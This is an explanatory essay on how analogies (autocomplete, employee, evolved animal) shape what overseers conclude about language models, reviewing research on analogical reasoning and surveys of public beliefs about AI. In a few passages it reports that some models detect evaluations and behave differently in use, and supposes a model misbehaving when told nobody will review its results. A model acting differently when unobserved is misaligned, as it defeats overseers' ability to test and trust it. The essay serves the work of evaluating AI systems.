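# When analogies help people who oversee AI systems, and when they mislead them

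## What is an analogy, and when does it count as helping an overseer?

An analogy is a comparison that applies relations from a familiar thing to an unfamiliar one, suggesting new conclusions about the unfamiliar thing. Philosophers call the familiar thing the source and the unfamiliar thing the target. When a teacher explains electric current by comparing it to water in a pipe, the water is the source and the current is the target. People often use analogies to discuss artificial intelligence because the systems are new and people must make decisions about them before the science is finished. Many of those decisions are made by overseers, the people whose job is to judge, approve, monitor or regulate an AI system, such as evaluators, operators, officials and judges.

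Suppose an overseer must decide whether to approve a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model has passed its tests, but the results alone do not show whether it will behave the same way in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark scores do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system may fail. In one of the report's examples, a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. So the overseer also has to rely on some picture of what kind of thing the model is.

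Overseers with the same test results would do different work next if they used different analogies for the model. An overseer who compares it to autocomplete, the phone feature that suggests the next word, should expect it to behave in use as it did in testing wherever the incoming text is similar, because a phone keyboard works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The sensible precaution is to test the model on realistic text. An overseer who thinks of the model as an employee will worry that good results may overstate good conduct, because employees on probation know they are being watched and have reasons to behave well. That overseer should make unannounced checks. An overseer who thinks of an evolved animal should expect trouble in surroundings unlike those of training, whether or not anyone is watching. Animals behave in ways that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce,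 even where those behaviours no longer help. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest horizon, which used to lead them to the sea but now sometimes leads them to a hotel. This overseer should look for differences between the model's surroundings in training and in use.

### How a comparison produces a conclusion

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) proposed an account of how people draw conclusions from comparisons. She observed that good analogies often join things that look nothing alike. A battery and a reservoir differ in size, shape, colour and substance, but the analogy works because both store energy and release it to power something else. She therefore distinguished attributes, which describe a single object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more objects (the planet revolves around the sun). Higher-order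 relations connect other relations, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve.

Her main example is the comparison of the hydrogen atom to the solar system. To follow it, a person pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, and then lines up the relations on each side. Attributes drop out at once; nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow. But relations do not all survive either. The sun is more massive than the planet and also hotter than the planet, and only the first of these carries over to the atom. Gentner's explanation is what she called the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system over relations that stand alone. The connections are visible in the equations for the two systems:

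Solar system: F = G × m(sun) × m(planet) / R² = m(planet) × a(planet) = m(sun) × a(sun)

Atom: F = k × q(nucleus) × q(electron) / R² = m(electron) × a(electron) = m(nucleus) × a(nucleus)

F is the size of the force between the two bodies, R the distance between them, m mass, a acceleration and q the size of the electric charge; G and k are constants. Both bodies feel the same force, so the lighter one accelerates more, and that is why it does the circling. Make the planet heavier than the sun and the sun would have to go round the planet. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution all constrain one another. Temperature appears nowhere in the equations, so "hotter than" has nothing to hold on to and stays behind. (A person need not know the equations, Gentner added. A vague sense that force, mass and motion hang together is often enough.)

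The last step produces new conclusions. A student might know only two things about atoms, that the nucleus attracts the electron and that it is far heavier. The sun also attracts a planet and is far heavier, and the planet revolves around the sun, so the student concludes that the electron revolves around the nucleus. Gentner calls such a conclusion a candidate inference. Her rules describe which inferences people will draw from the form of what they know, but whether an inference is plausible is, in her words, "a separate matter". Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, repeats that analogy does not guarantee true conclusions, and that people still have to check each inference against what they know of the target.

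The same student might then reason that because planets attract one another, electrons do too. In fact, electrons repel one another. The student draws this false inference from the same well-connected system of forces as the earlier one, and by the same steps, so the student can't tell from the reasoning which inference is false.

That is a large part of why analogies can produce confident error, meaning a wrong prediction that a person holds with high confidence because the analogy made it seem obvious. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), reviewing the experiments, noted that adults judge an analogy to be more apt and more sound when its source and target share a connected system of relations. But an analogy can have that structure and still lead to a wrong conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of inferring that simple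 life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is frozen today and was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars is more like Antarctica. Yet life is less likely there now than it was then, because cold works against life.

The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose work the same entry describes, proposed two conditions that do bear on plausibility. The source must show a clear connection between the shared features and the further feature one wants to infer, and there must be no critical disanalogy. A disanalogy is a relation that holds in the source but fails in the target. For the employee comparison, this means asking why employees behave better when watched. Presumably they know that someone is assessing them and they want to keep the job. The overseer then has to find out whether anything in the model corresponds to that knowledge and that desire,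 and counting other similarities between chatbots and office workers will not help.

People tend instead to retrieve cases that look like the one in front of them. In an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), which Gentner describes, participants had to argue for a course of action by comparing the situation to something else. They had all seen popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, whose plots offered a fitting comparison. Seventy percent used the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, compared with thirty percent when only the underlying relations matched. A chatbot that writes "I" and apologises for its mistakes looks a lot like a human colleague on the surface, which explains why a colleague comes to mind but is a poor reason to expect a colleague's motives.

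### Where discovery and error come from

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse divided every analogy into a positive, a negative and a neutral part. Her standard case, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, compares gas molecules to billiard balls. Mass belongs to the positive analogy because balls and molecules both have it, while colour belongs to the negative analogy because only the balls have it. The neutral analogy covers what is true of the balls but not yet known to be true or false of the molecules, for instance whether the two have the same cross-section when they collide.

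Only the neutral part can teach people something new about the target, because the positive part repeats what they already know about it and the negative part is what they have already learned to ignore. CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models* reproduces a passage in which Hesse values analogies because people know more about the source than about the subject of the theory, and so can extend the theory by extending the comparison. Extending the comparison can also mislead them, because it means guessing about something unknown, and a wrong guess looks the same beforehand as a right one.

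The history of science has many analogies that helped and many that misled. Gentner (1980), in *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science*, contrasted the explanation of light by water waves, which helped, with the explanation of chemical processes by living ones such as putrefaction, which misled. Sometimes a single analogy helps at first and misleads later. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, with electrons on planet-like orbits, succeeded for hydrogen. When physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, the neutral analogies proved to be negative, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it in Hesse's terms. The model's success with hydrogen was evidence about hydrogen, but it did not show that the model would have trouble with helium.

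### When a comparison hardens into a belief

An analogy that a person uses often enough can become a mental model, the picture of how a system works that the person relies on to predict what it will do. A folk theory is a broader, informal explanation of how a whole area of technology or nature works, and experts hold folk theories as well as lay people. A misconception is a stable wrong belief of this kind that repeatedly leads to the same wrong predictions.

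*Mental Models, Psychology of* (Gentner, 2002) describes Willett Kempton's interviews with householders about home heating. Some thought of the thermostat as a valve, like a car's accelerator, so that turning it higher would make the furnace work harder. In most houses, the furnace runs at a constant rate and the thermostat only sets the temperature at which it stops. Records from real homes showed some families constantly adjusting the dial and pushing it to extremes, which makes sense if the thermostat is a valve but wastes fuel. Instruction doesn't reliably correct such mistaken models. Many students who have taken physics courses still expect a ball whirled on a string to keep curving after the string is let go.

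Professionals can also be misled by a wrong picture of how a system works. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators saw that the cooling water was at high pressure, took this to mean that the reactor held too much water, and pumped large amounts out. On Gentner's account, the water level was actually so dangerously low that the water was turning to steam, which raised the pressure. The instrument was working and its reading was correct, but the operators misinterpreted it because their picture of the reactor was wrong. An overseer reading an AI system's test results is in much the same position, since accurate results can also be misinterpreted.

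### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as short pieces called tokens and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Repeating these steps can produce a whole essay.

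Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, a program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Whatever improves prediction, such as the rules of French or the facts of chemistry, tends to end up in the weights without anyone programming it in, and in a form that people find hard to read. After pretraining alone, the network continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

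Post-training turns the network into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, on judgments about which of two answers is better, and on rewards for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. This training favours whatever scored well, which may not be what the designers intended. Developers increasingly use post-training to improve ability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international report.

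After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed, so it does not learn from its users as a new colleague would. Its context does change from moment to moment. The context is all the text the model receives at that point, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the model's own earlier output. If a chatbot seems to remember a user from last week, some program has saved a note and put it back into the context. An AI agent is a language model in a loop. A program supplies a task and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text until the task is finished.

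If the same weights run in testing and in use, any difference in behaviour must come from the context, the tools and software around the model, or chance in the picking of tokens. The overseer can also sort the employee comparison in Hesse's way. Both employee and model can follow written instructions (positive). The employee learns lastingly from each day's work, while the model's weights do not change (negative). Whether the model behaves differently when observed, and whether it does so for an employee's reasons, are at first open questions (neutral). The first now has an answer, since some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to the press release published as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This does not show that they do so for an employee's reasons.

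### Three ways to predict a machine

Many arguments about AI analogies are really about how to predict a complicated system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named three ways to do this in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Taking the physical stance means predicting what a system will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Taking the design stance means predicting it from what the system and its parts are for, assuming they work properly. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do whatever is most reasonable given those beliefs and goals.

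Dennett's example was a chess computer. In principle, someone could predict its moves by tracing every current through its circuits, but this is hopeless in practice. Someone could also follow its program, but by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict that way. A human opponent does best to work out the strongest move and expect the computer to play it. Dennett did not claim that the computer really has beliefs, and the predictions are the same whatever we call the states we ascribe to it. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer and the physical stance when repairing it.

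Design-stance predictions fail when something breaks, while intentional-stance predictions fail when the design is poor, because they assume the system will find and take the reasonable action. The design stance is only partly available for language models, because developers designed the training but not the structures it produced in the weights.

Comparing a model to autocomplete takes the design stance, because it assumes that the model performs a function, predicting text. Comparing it to an employee invites the intentional stance. Comparing it to an evolved animal offers a reason for taking that stance. Dennett imagined explorers on a planet of utterly strange creatures. He argued that if the creatures had evolved by natural selection, the explorers could ascribe beliefs and desires to them and expect to make useful predictions, because selection would have fitted the creatures to their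 needs. Whether training a network justifies the same approach is an empirical question.

### The standard: correct predictions, made in advance

An analogy helps people if it leads them to correct predictions they would not otherwise have made, and misleads them if it leads them to confident but wrong ones. This test is stricter than asking whether an analogy feels illuminating. It is also more useful to overseers, who have to act on predictions of what the system will do next.

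Benjamin Franklin met the standard in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, but nobody knew whether it also attracted lightning. Franklin thought it probably did and wrote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, "Let the experiment be made." His prediction was definite, went beyond what people knew, came before the test, and was right. If it had been wrong, the analogy would have done little harm, because Franklin treated it as something to test, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island acted on theirs.

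An analogy can help with one question and mislead on another. In Gentner's account of experiments on electricity, people who pictured current as flowing water reasoned better about batteries, and people who pictured a moving crowd reasoned better about resistors. So an overseer can ask separately whether comparing a language model to an employee gives right answers about its behaviour under observation, its memory, its honesty or its skill, instead of asking whether the model is "really" like an employee.

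An analogy doesn't help an overseer merely by fitting facts that are already known. For example, some models behave differently in tests than in real use, and several analogies can explain this afterwards. Someone who compares the model to an employee can say it knows it is being watched. Someone who compares it to autocomplete can say that tests contain telltale wording, and that different wording leads to different continuations. Someone who compares it to an evolved animal can say that the test is a familiar habitat and the real world a strange one. Dennett noticed the same habit in everyday judgments of people. When someone acts unexpectedly, observers first revise what they suppose the person knew or wanted, and only much later doubt that the person is acting rationally at all. With enough revisions like these, people can make an analogy fit any behaviour.

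To distinguish the comparisons, the overseer can change one thing and write down beforehand what should happen under each. Suppose the overseer keeps a test the same but adds a line to the context saying that nobody will review the results. If the model is like an employee on probation, it should behave worse, especially where misconduct would help it complete the task. If it is like autocomplete, its behavior should shift towards whatever usually follows such a line in text, which might be better or worse. Any advantage from misconduct should then matter only through its effect on the wording.

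## What do studies of learning say about how analogies help and mislead?

Psychologists test analogies by giving people different comparisons for the same thing and checking what they conclude. The participants have mostly been students, and the topics mostly physics, medicine and puzzles. Researchers can mark conclusions about those topics right or wrong, but they often can't do so for conclusions about language models.

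### Water, crowds and electric current

People who say that electricity "flows" may be thinking of water, or they may just be using the usual word. Gentner and Gentner (1983) tested which was true in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*. They argued that if people reason with a comparison, then people who use different comparisons should get different problems right and wrong.

They studied two analogies for an electric circuit. In the first, current is water moving through pipes, a battery is a reservoir or pump, and a resistor (a component that limits the current) is a narrow stretch of pipe. In the second, current is a crowd hurrying down a corridor, and a resistor is a barrier with a narrow gate in it. Voltage corresponds to water pressure in the first and to how hard the crowd pushes in the second. In both, current increases with voltage and decreases with resistance, which fits Ohm's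 law, I = V / R, where I is the current, V the voltage and R the resistance.

The test problems added a second, identical battery or resistor to a circuit with one battery and one resistor. Two components are in series if they sit one after the other on the same path, and in parallel if they sit on side-by-side branches.

| What is added | Current, compared with the simple circuit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
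| A battery in series | Double | The voltages add up: 2V / R |
| A battery in parallel | The same | The voltage is still V: V / R |
| A resistor in series | Half | The resistances add up: V / 2R |
| A resistor in parallel | Double | Each branch carries V / R, and there are two |

Beginners can get the series circuits right by assuming that more batteries mean more current and more resistors mean less. That rule fails for both parallel circuits, where the two analogies should lead people to different answers.

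The water analogy should help people reason about batteries. Stacking one reservoir on top of another doubles the height of the water and the pressure at the outlet, while placing them side by side changes neither. But people who picture pipes tend to see two resistors as two obstacles and expect less flow, however the resistors are arranged. The crowd analogy should help with resistors, because two gates side by side let through twice as many people as one, but it is hard to think of anything in a crowd that combines the way batteries do.

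The water analogy implies the right answer about resistors, since two narrow pipes side by side carry more water than one, but people find this harder to see with pipes than with gates. One person Gentner and Gentner interviewed began with water, decided that the split pipe "just functions as one big pipe of some obscure description", and predicted less current. When the experimenter suggested a crowd instead, the same person quickly worked out that the current would rise.

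In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physical science answered questions about the four circuits and then reported how they had pictured electricity. The analysis covered only the 15 who had used one picture throughout. Seven had used water and had also shown that they understood how reservoirs behave, and eight had used moving objects. The water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did the reverse. Neither group was significantly better overall. The paper reports the difference in pattern as statistically significant, F(1,13) = 4.53, p < .05, but that F value gives a p of about .053, slightly above the usual threshold. The students had also chosen their own pictures, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

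The second experiment dealt with that problem by teaching the analogies. Eighteen students with little or no knowledge of electronics each read a page presenting one of three analogies: water from a reservoir (five people), water from a pump (six), or a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker (seven). Gentner and Gentner predicted that the mice would help most with parallel resistors and that the reservoir would help most with parallel batteries.

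The first prediction held up fairly well. The mouse group said 93 percent of the time that the current with parallel resistors would be at least as great as in the simple circuit. The two water groups together said so 63 percent of the time. This measure is lenient because it counts "the same" as a success when the right answer is "greater". On a second task, where only "greater" counted, the mouse group scored 71 percent, the pump group 50 percent and the reservoir group 40 percent, but with so few people those differences were not significant.

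The second prediction failed. Asked whether parallel batteries give the same voltage as a single battery, the reservoir group was right 40 percent of the time, the pump group 33 percent and the mouse group 64 percent, with no significant differences. On the other task, the mouse group, which had been expected to struggle with batteries, scored 86 percent, significantly better than the pump group's 33 percent and the reservoir group's 20 percent.

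Gentner and Gentner also tested what the participants knew about water and crowds, and the results explained part of the failure. The reservoir group scored only 35 percent on questions about flow when the sources of pressure were combined. In later interviews, even college-educated people described water as strong near the source and weaker as it went round the pipes, and people made the same mistake about current. Participants could not use the analogy to learn what they did not already know about reservoirs. Their prior knowledge does not explain why the mouse group did so well on batteries, however, since that group scored just 32 percent on the matching questions about mice. Gentner and Gentner also suspected that one page of reading was too little to make everyone adopt a new picture of electricity.

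The numbers are small, but together the two experiments modestly support the idea that an analogy can be good for one question about a system and bad for another. The failed prediction suggests another risk. Someone who compares a language model to a brain relies on their own beliefs about brains, and if those are wrong, they may carry the error over to the model.

### Why the useful analogy often goes unnoticed

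Participants in the second electricity experiment were given an analogy. Outside the laboratory, people often have to think of one themselves, and they are surprisingly bad at it.

In experiments published in 1980, Gick and Holyoak used a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its way, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Usually only about 10 percent of people or fewer think of this without help.

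Before seeing the puzzle, participants memorised three stories, supposedly for a test of recall. In one, a general wanted to capture a fortress where many roads met. The roads were mined so that a large force would set off the explosives but a small group could pass safely. The general split the army into small groups, sent each down a different road, and captured the fortress. When the experimenters mentioned that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 of 12 people (92 percent) solved the puzzle. Without that remark, 3 of 15 did (20 percent), and Gick and Holyoak thought that probably only one of those three had used the story. Both groups recalled the story about equally well, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

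In a later version, people read only the general's story, and about 43 percent found the solution before any hint. The rate depends on the set-up, but many people who had just read and recalled the story still didn't connect it with the puzzle until they were told to. Bauernschmidt's later replication, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, found that people without a hint did no better than people who had never read the story.

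Surface resemblance makes an analogy much easier to notice. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) tested students whose psychology textbook had covered the tumour puzzle. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students tried a new puzzle about using lasers to mend the filament of a sealed light bulb without breaking the glass. Lasers are much more like the X-rays in the tumour puzzle than an army is. Without a hint, 81 percent found the solution of converging beams, compared with 10 percent of students who had used other textbooks.

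The same tendency can lead people to the wrong precedent. Holyoak and Koh describe an experiment by Gilovich (1981) in which superficial resemblances to real historical events influenced the responses people recommended to imaginary political crises.

A good analogy also has a cost, which Gick and Holyoak found when they counted the other ideas people had. People who had read the general's story proposed an average of 1.17 solutions besides the converging rays, compared with 2.12 among people who had read no story. Only 2 percent of the first group suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, against 28 percent of the second. In this puzzle the narrowing did little harm, because the story led to a good answer. In another experiment participants first had to devise a plan for the general themselves, and many proposed sending small groups down one road in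 succession. Of those, 42 percent went on to suggest spreading the ray treatment out over time, compared with 14 percent of everyone else. That idea fails, since the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. (The instructions asked for every idea, including ones people might reject, so some may have known it was no good.)

### Comparing two cases

People are more likely to use an analogy if they have first compared two examples of it. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, proposed that someone who sees what two stories have in common can form a general idea of the problem, without details such as armies and fortresses, and then recognise it in a new setting. In their experiments, some people read two stories with the same solution, the second about a fire chief who had people throw buckets of water from all sides at once. They solved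 the tumour puzzle more often than people who read one such story and an unrelated one.

Analogies help more when people actually make the comparison. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, gave both stories to two groups and asked only one group to describe how the stories were alike. Before any hint, 47 percent of that group solved the puzzle, compared with 16 percent of the other group.

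But in the next experiment, the benefit disappeared when participants spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the puzzle. The two rates fell to 11 and 10 percent, about what people manage with no story at all, and after a week they were 7 and 6 percent. Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got people to use the analogy unprompted after a week, but only by using three stories instead of two, asking detailed questions that directed attention to the relevant parts, and slightly rewording the puzzle. An afternoon's training with two well-chosen examples may therefore have less lasting effect than the results at the end of the session suggest.

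### How a single analogy plants a misconception

*Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) found that analogies teachers had chosen with care could later become obstacles for medical students. In open-ended discussions about the heart, blood and muscles, students repeatedly reduced a complicated subject to the part that a familiar comparison covered. The paper lists eight ways this happens.

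| How the analogy misleads | Example from medicine |
|---|---|
| A prominent feature of the source has side effects on people's thinking | Household pipes are rigid. Students know that blood vessels stretch, but still treat everything that opposes blood flow as simple resistance, as it is in a rigid pipe |
| The source lacks something important | Plumbing has steady pressure, so students leave out the effect of the heart speeding up the blood with each beat |
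| People add a feature that the target lacks | A single muscle fibre loses force when overstretched, so students assume that the whole heart does too |
| People carry over a detail they hadn't thought about | Skeletal muscle always works at full activation, so students overlook the fact that activation varies in heart muscle |
| The analogy describes appearances and leaves out causes | A failing heart looks like a stretched, saggy balloon, so students assume that stretching made it fail |
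| The picture is at the wrong scale | Teachers compare the lung's air sacs to soap bubbles, but the important difference lies inside the bubble's thin wall |
| A technical term has an everyday meaning | "Compliance" means the stretchiness of a vessel, but students think of the vessel giving way or obeying orders |
| Loose wording has misleading overtones | Teachers speak of blood "draining" between heartbeats, so students miss that the arteries spring back and push it along |

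Three of these errors combine in a common misunderstanding of heart failure. Stretching a muscle fibre makes it pull harder up to a point, and then weakens its pull. The heart likewise pumps more blood the fuller it is before a beat, until its output levels off. Both curves rise and then flatten, and many students assume that the heart's curve must eventually drop as the fibre's does, and conclude that a heart fails because it has stretched too far. According to Spiro and colleagues, the heart's curve has no such drop in a living body. They explain that the heart fails because the processes that activate its muscle break down, and that it enlarges as a result.

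Students accepted this comparison without apparent doubt, and Spiro and colleagues suggested several reasons. The two graphs look alike, both tissues are called muscle, and failing hearts are enlarged. The comparison also spares students from learning a second mechanism. Each of these makes the others look more convincing, although none is evidence about why hearts fail. The same mistake appeared among some physicians and in popular medical textbooks, so further training did not always remove it.

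Warnings did not reliably help either. Teachers and textbooks often said explicitly that an analogy was incomplete, and students still tended to keep the analogy and lose the warning. Spiro and colleagues therefore proposed correcting an analogy with more analogies, each chosen for something the earlier ones got wrong. Their example starts from a common way of teaching how a muscle fibre contracts, which is to compare the tiny arms inside it to the oars of a rowing crew. That conveys the many small arms moving back and forth, but it wrongly suggests that they all pull together and in one direction. The sequence then goes as follows:

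- Two crews in one boat, facing each other, show that the pull is towards the middle.
- A turnbuckle, a threaded device that draws two rods together, adds that the arms are attached to something and that the fibre can shorten only so far.
- A woven finger trap, the toy that tightens when pulled, shows the limit on stretching and how the fibre gets thinner as it lengthens.
- A galley whose master calls out which rowers are to row shows that only some of the arms work on any one stroke.

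Learners keep all of these analogies in mind as one combined picture and focus on the part that suits the question. For a stretched muscle they would focus on the finger trap, and for a shortened one, the turnbuckle.

The paper explains how such errors work better than it shows how common they are. It gives no counts, and students were not randomly assigned to learn with or without a given analogy, so some might have made the same errors without it. Spiro and colleagues had seen the remedy work informally but had not finished testing it experimentally.

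### Analogies against plain explanation

In *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, Donnelly and McDaniel (1993) ran four experiments to test whether people learn better from an analogy or from a plain account of the same material. They used multiple-choice questions about the basic details of a concept and about what followed from it. People who had read the plain version consistently did better on the details, while people who had read the analogy did better on the inferences. In one of the experiments, this pattern was especially strong among people new to science.

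So an analogy can help people reason about something while leaving them with a weaker grasp of the facts. An overseer may become better at working out what a system would do but worse at remembering facts about it. This loss may be avoidable. In a follow-up reported in *Learning with Analogy and Elaborative Interrogation*, McDaniel and Donnelly found that highlighting key words in a text that contained an analogy raised factual learning to about the level achieved with plain text. Adding schematic pictures made no difference.

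Other studies have found smaller effects, or none. *The Use of Analogies in Learning Scientific Concepts in Psychology*, an article in the *Philippine Journal of Psychology*, describes an experiment by Halpern (1987) in which analogies gave no advantage on inference questions. In another, by Vosniadou and Schommer (1988), analogies did not necessarily lead to more inferences, but did not lead to more wrong ones either. So analogies do not always mislead learners the way they misled the medical students. The danger is probably greatest when the subject is complicated and the learner stops at the first comparison.

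In *Teaching by Analogy*, a review of research on teaching, Gray and Holyoak conclude that analogies usually improve learning if the learner already understands the source. Several of the studies they cite found that people with more prior knowledge benefited most. They also mention research suggesting that analogies may harm less able students.

A more direct way to deal with a misconception is to name it and say why it is wrong, in what researchers call a refutation text. A refutation text for householders who treat the thermostat as a valve would describe that belief, call it false and explain what the dial does. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) pooled dozens of comparisons with ordinary texts and found a moderate average advantage for refutation. One possible reason the medical students forgot their teachers' warnings is that "this analogy has limits"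 gives a student nothing to put in the analogy's place, whereas a refutation names the wrong conclusion and supplies the right one.

### Do analogies make people overconfident?

People overestimate how well they understand how things work, even when nobody has given them an analogy. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how some of them worked and rate themselves again. Their ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for procedures and the plots of films. People who can picture a device and say what its parts are for seem to assume they also know how the parts produce the result.

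An analogy might easily make this worse, since it gives people a vivid picture and a ready supply of words. Rozenblit and Keil did not test that, because they did not compare participants with and without an analogy. Spiro and colleagues thought that analogies lulled students into believing they fully understood, but they based this on an impression from their discussions and did not measure it. The most direct evidence comes from *Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension* (Jaeger and Wiley, 2015), which reported that analogies in science texts could make readers worse at judging how well they had understood the texts. So there is some evidence that analogies can inflate confidence, but much less than there is that they change which conclusions people draw.

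### From students to people who judge AI

None of these experiments asked anyone to assess an AI system. Professional overseers know more than first-year students, have more than an hour, and can check their conclusions with colleagues. But their subject is harder. Ohm's law gives the right answer for every circuit in Gentner and Gentner's test, and nobody has an equally simple law for what a language model will do.

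The finding most likely to carry over to people who oversee AI is that people with different analogies reach different conclusions about the same system. This happened with analogies people already had and, less clearly, with ones they had just learned, and it doesn't seem specific to electricity. Misleading analogies probably affect professionals too, since some physicians made the same mistake about the heart as the students. The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over. Within a single series of experiments, the share of people who solved the tumour puzzle before any hint about the general's story ranged from 20 to about 43 percent, so there is little basis for expecting a particular figure among safety evaluators or judges.

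The remedies are harder to apply to AI oversight, because most of them require someone who already knows the right answer. Physiologists could list what the rowing crew gets wrong about muscle and pick a better comparison for each point. A refutation text also needs a settled fact to replace the error. Some facts about language models are settled enough, such as that the weights normally stay fixed after release. But nobody can yet write a refutation text on whether a model that behaves well in testing does so for anything like an employee's reasons. On such questions, an overseer can only treat the analogy as a guess and look for evidence about the model itself.

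## Which analogies do the public and officials use for AI, and do they change decisions?

In most of the experiments on learning, the experimenter supplied the analogy. But people usually get their analogies for AI from films, news stories, advertising or their own use of chatbots, so researchers have to find out what those analogies are before studying their effects.

### What Americans compare AI to

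For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) recruited about 1,000 US adults a month between May 2023 and August 2024, except for four months lost to technical problems. They asked each person to complete the sentence "AI is like" and explained that they cared about how people were thinking, not about accuracy. After removing answers that ChatGPT seemed to have written, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups into 20 main metaphors.

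Participants compared AI to many different things, most often a tool or a brain (10 percent each), a search engine (9 percent), an assistant or a robot (8 percent each), or a computer (7 percent). Smaller groups chose a genie, a mirror or a child (4 percent each), a teacher (3 percent), a friend (2 percent) or a god (1 percent). Only 57 people, about 0.5 percent, called AI a thief.

Some of these comparisons lead to wrong predictions if people take them seriously. One participant who chose a child as the analogy said that AI absorbs and learns from those around it. A released model normally doesn't learn this way, so correcting a chatbot today will not by itself improve its answers to someone else tomorrow.

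People's metaphors for AI became 34 percent more human-like over the period, by a measure from Cheng and colleagues. They had a program estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" sounds natural, so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like. Participants increasingly described AI as a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often as a computer or a search engine. Scores for warmth rose by 41 percent, while scores for competence fell by 8 percent. The changes in the named metaphors are easier to trust than the warmth scores, which are crude. Those scores depend on how close an answer's meaning is to lists of warm and cold words, and they count "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm.

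People who chose warmer and more competent metaphors trusted AI more. Demographic differences and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3 percent, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness explained another 6 percent. "Brain" and "god" were associated with higher trust, and "thief" with lower trust. But someone may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it, and Cheng and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their data which came first. Giving a metaphor first may also have influenced how participants answered the questions about trust.

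By 2026, many Americans no longer needed a comparison to say what AI was. In February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). About three in ten said chatbots or named a particular one, 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, and 3 percent mentioned search engines. Even so, about half of those surveyed did not use chatbots.

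### How people think a chatbot finds its answers

Knowing what a chatbot is for does not mean knowing how it works. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of their data on the education professor Punya Mishra's website, 86 percent knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Far fewer knew what happens when someone asks a question:

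| What people thought the chatbot was doing | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer written by a human in the background | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 44 percent choosing the database and 27 percent choosing guessing words. People were also unsure how AI learns to write. While 39 percent said it read huge amounts of text, 33 percent thought programmers had written down the rules.

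A much larger share of people chose the database than compared AI to a search engine or a library in Cheng and colleagues' study. This may be partly because the surveys took place at different times and because people pick an answer from a list more readily than they come up with it themselves. But the two answers are also compatible, since a person can call a chatbot a friend and still assume that it looks everything up. So the metaphor someone offers when asked may not be the mental model they rely on.

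If a chatbot looked up its answers in a database, every answer would already exist somewhere and every mistake would come from a mistaken record, so a chatbot could not invent a court case. Only 51 percent of those polled knew that a "hallucination" means the AI making something up, while 21 percent thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Experience again did not seem to help, since 49 percent of users and 52 percent of non-users gave the right answer. Mishra's site suggests that the database picture leads people to trust chatbots too much. This is plausible, but the analysis does not compare trust between people who held that picture and people who did not.

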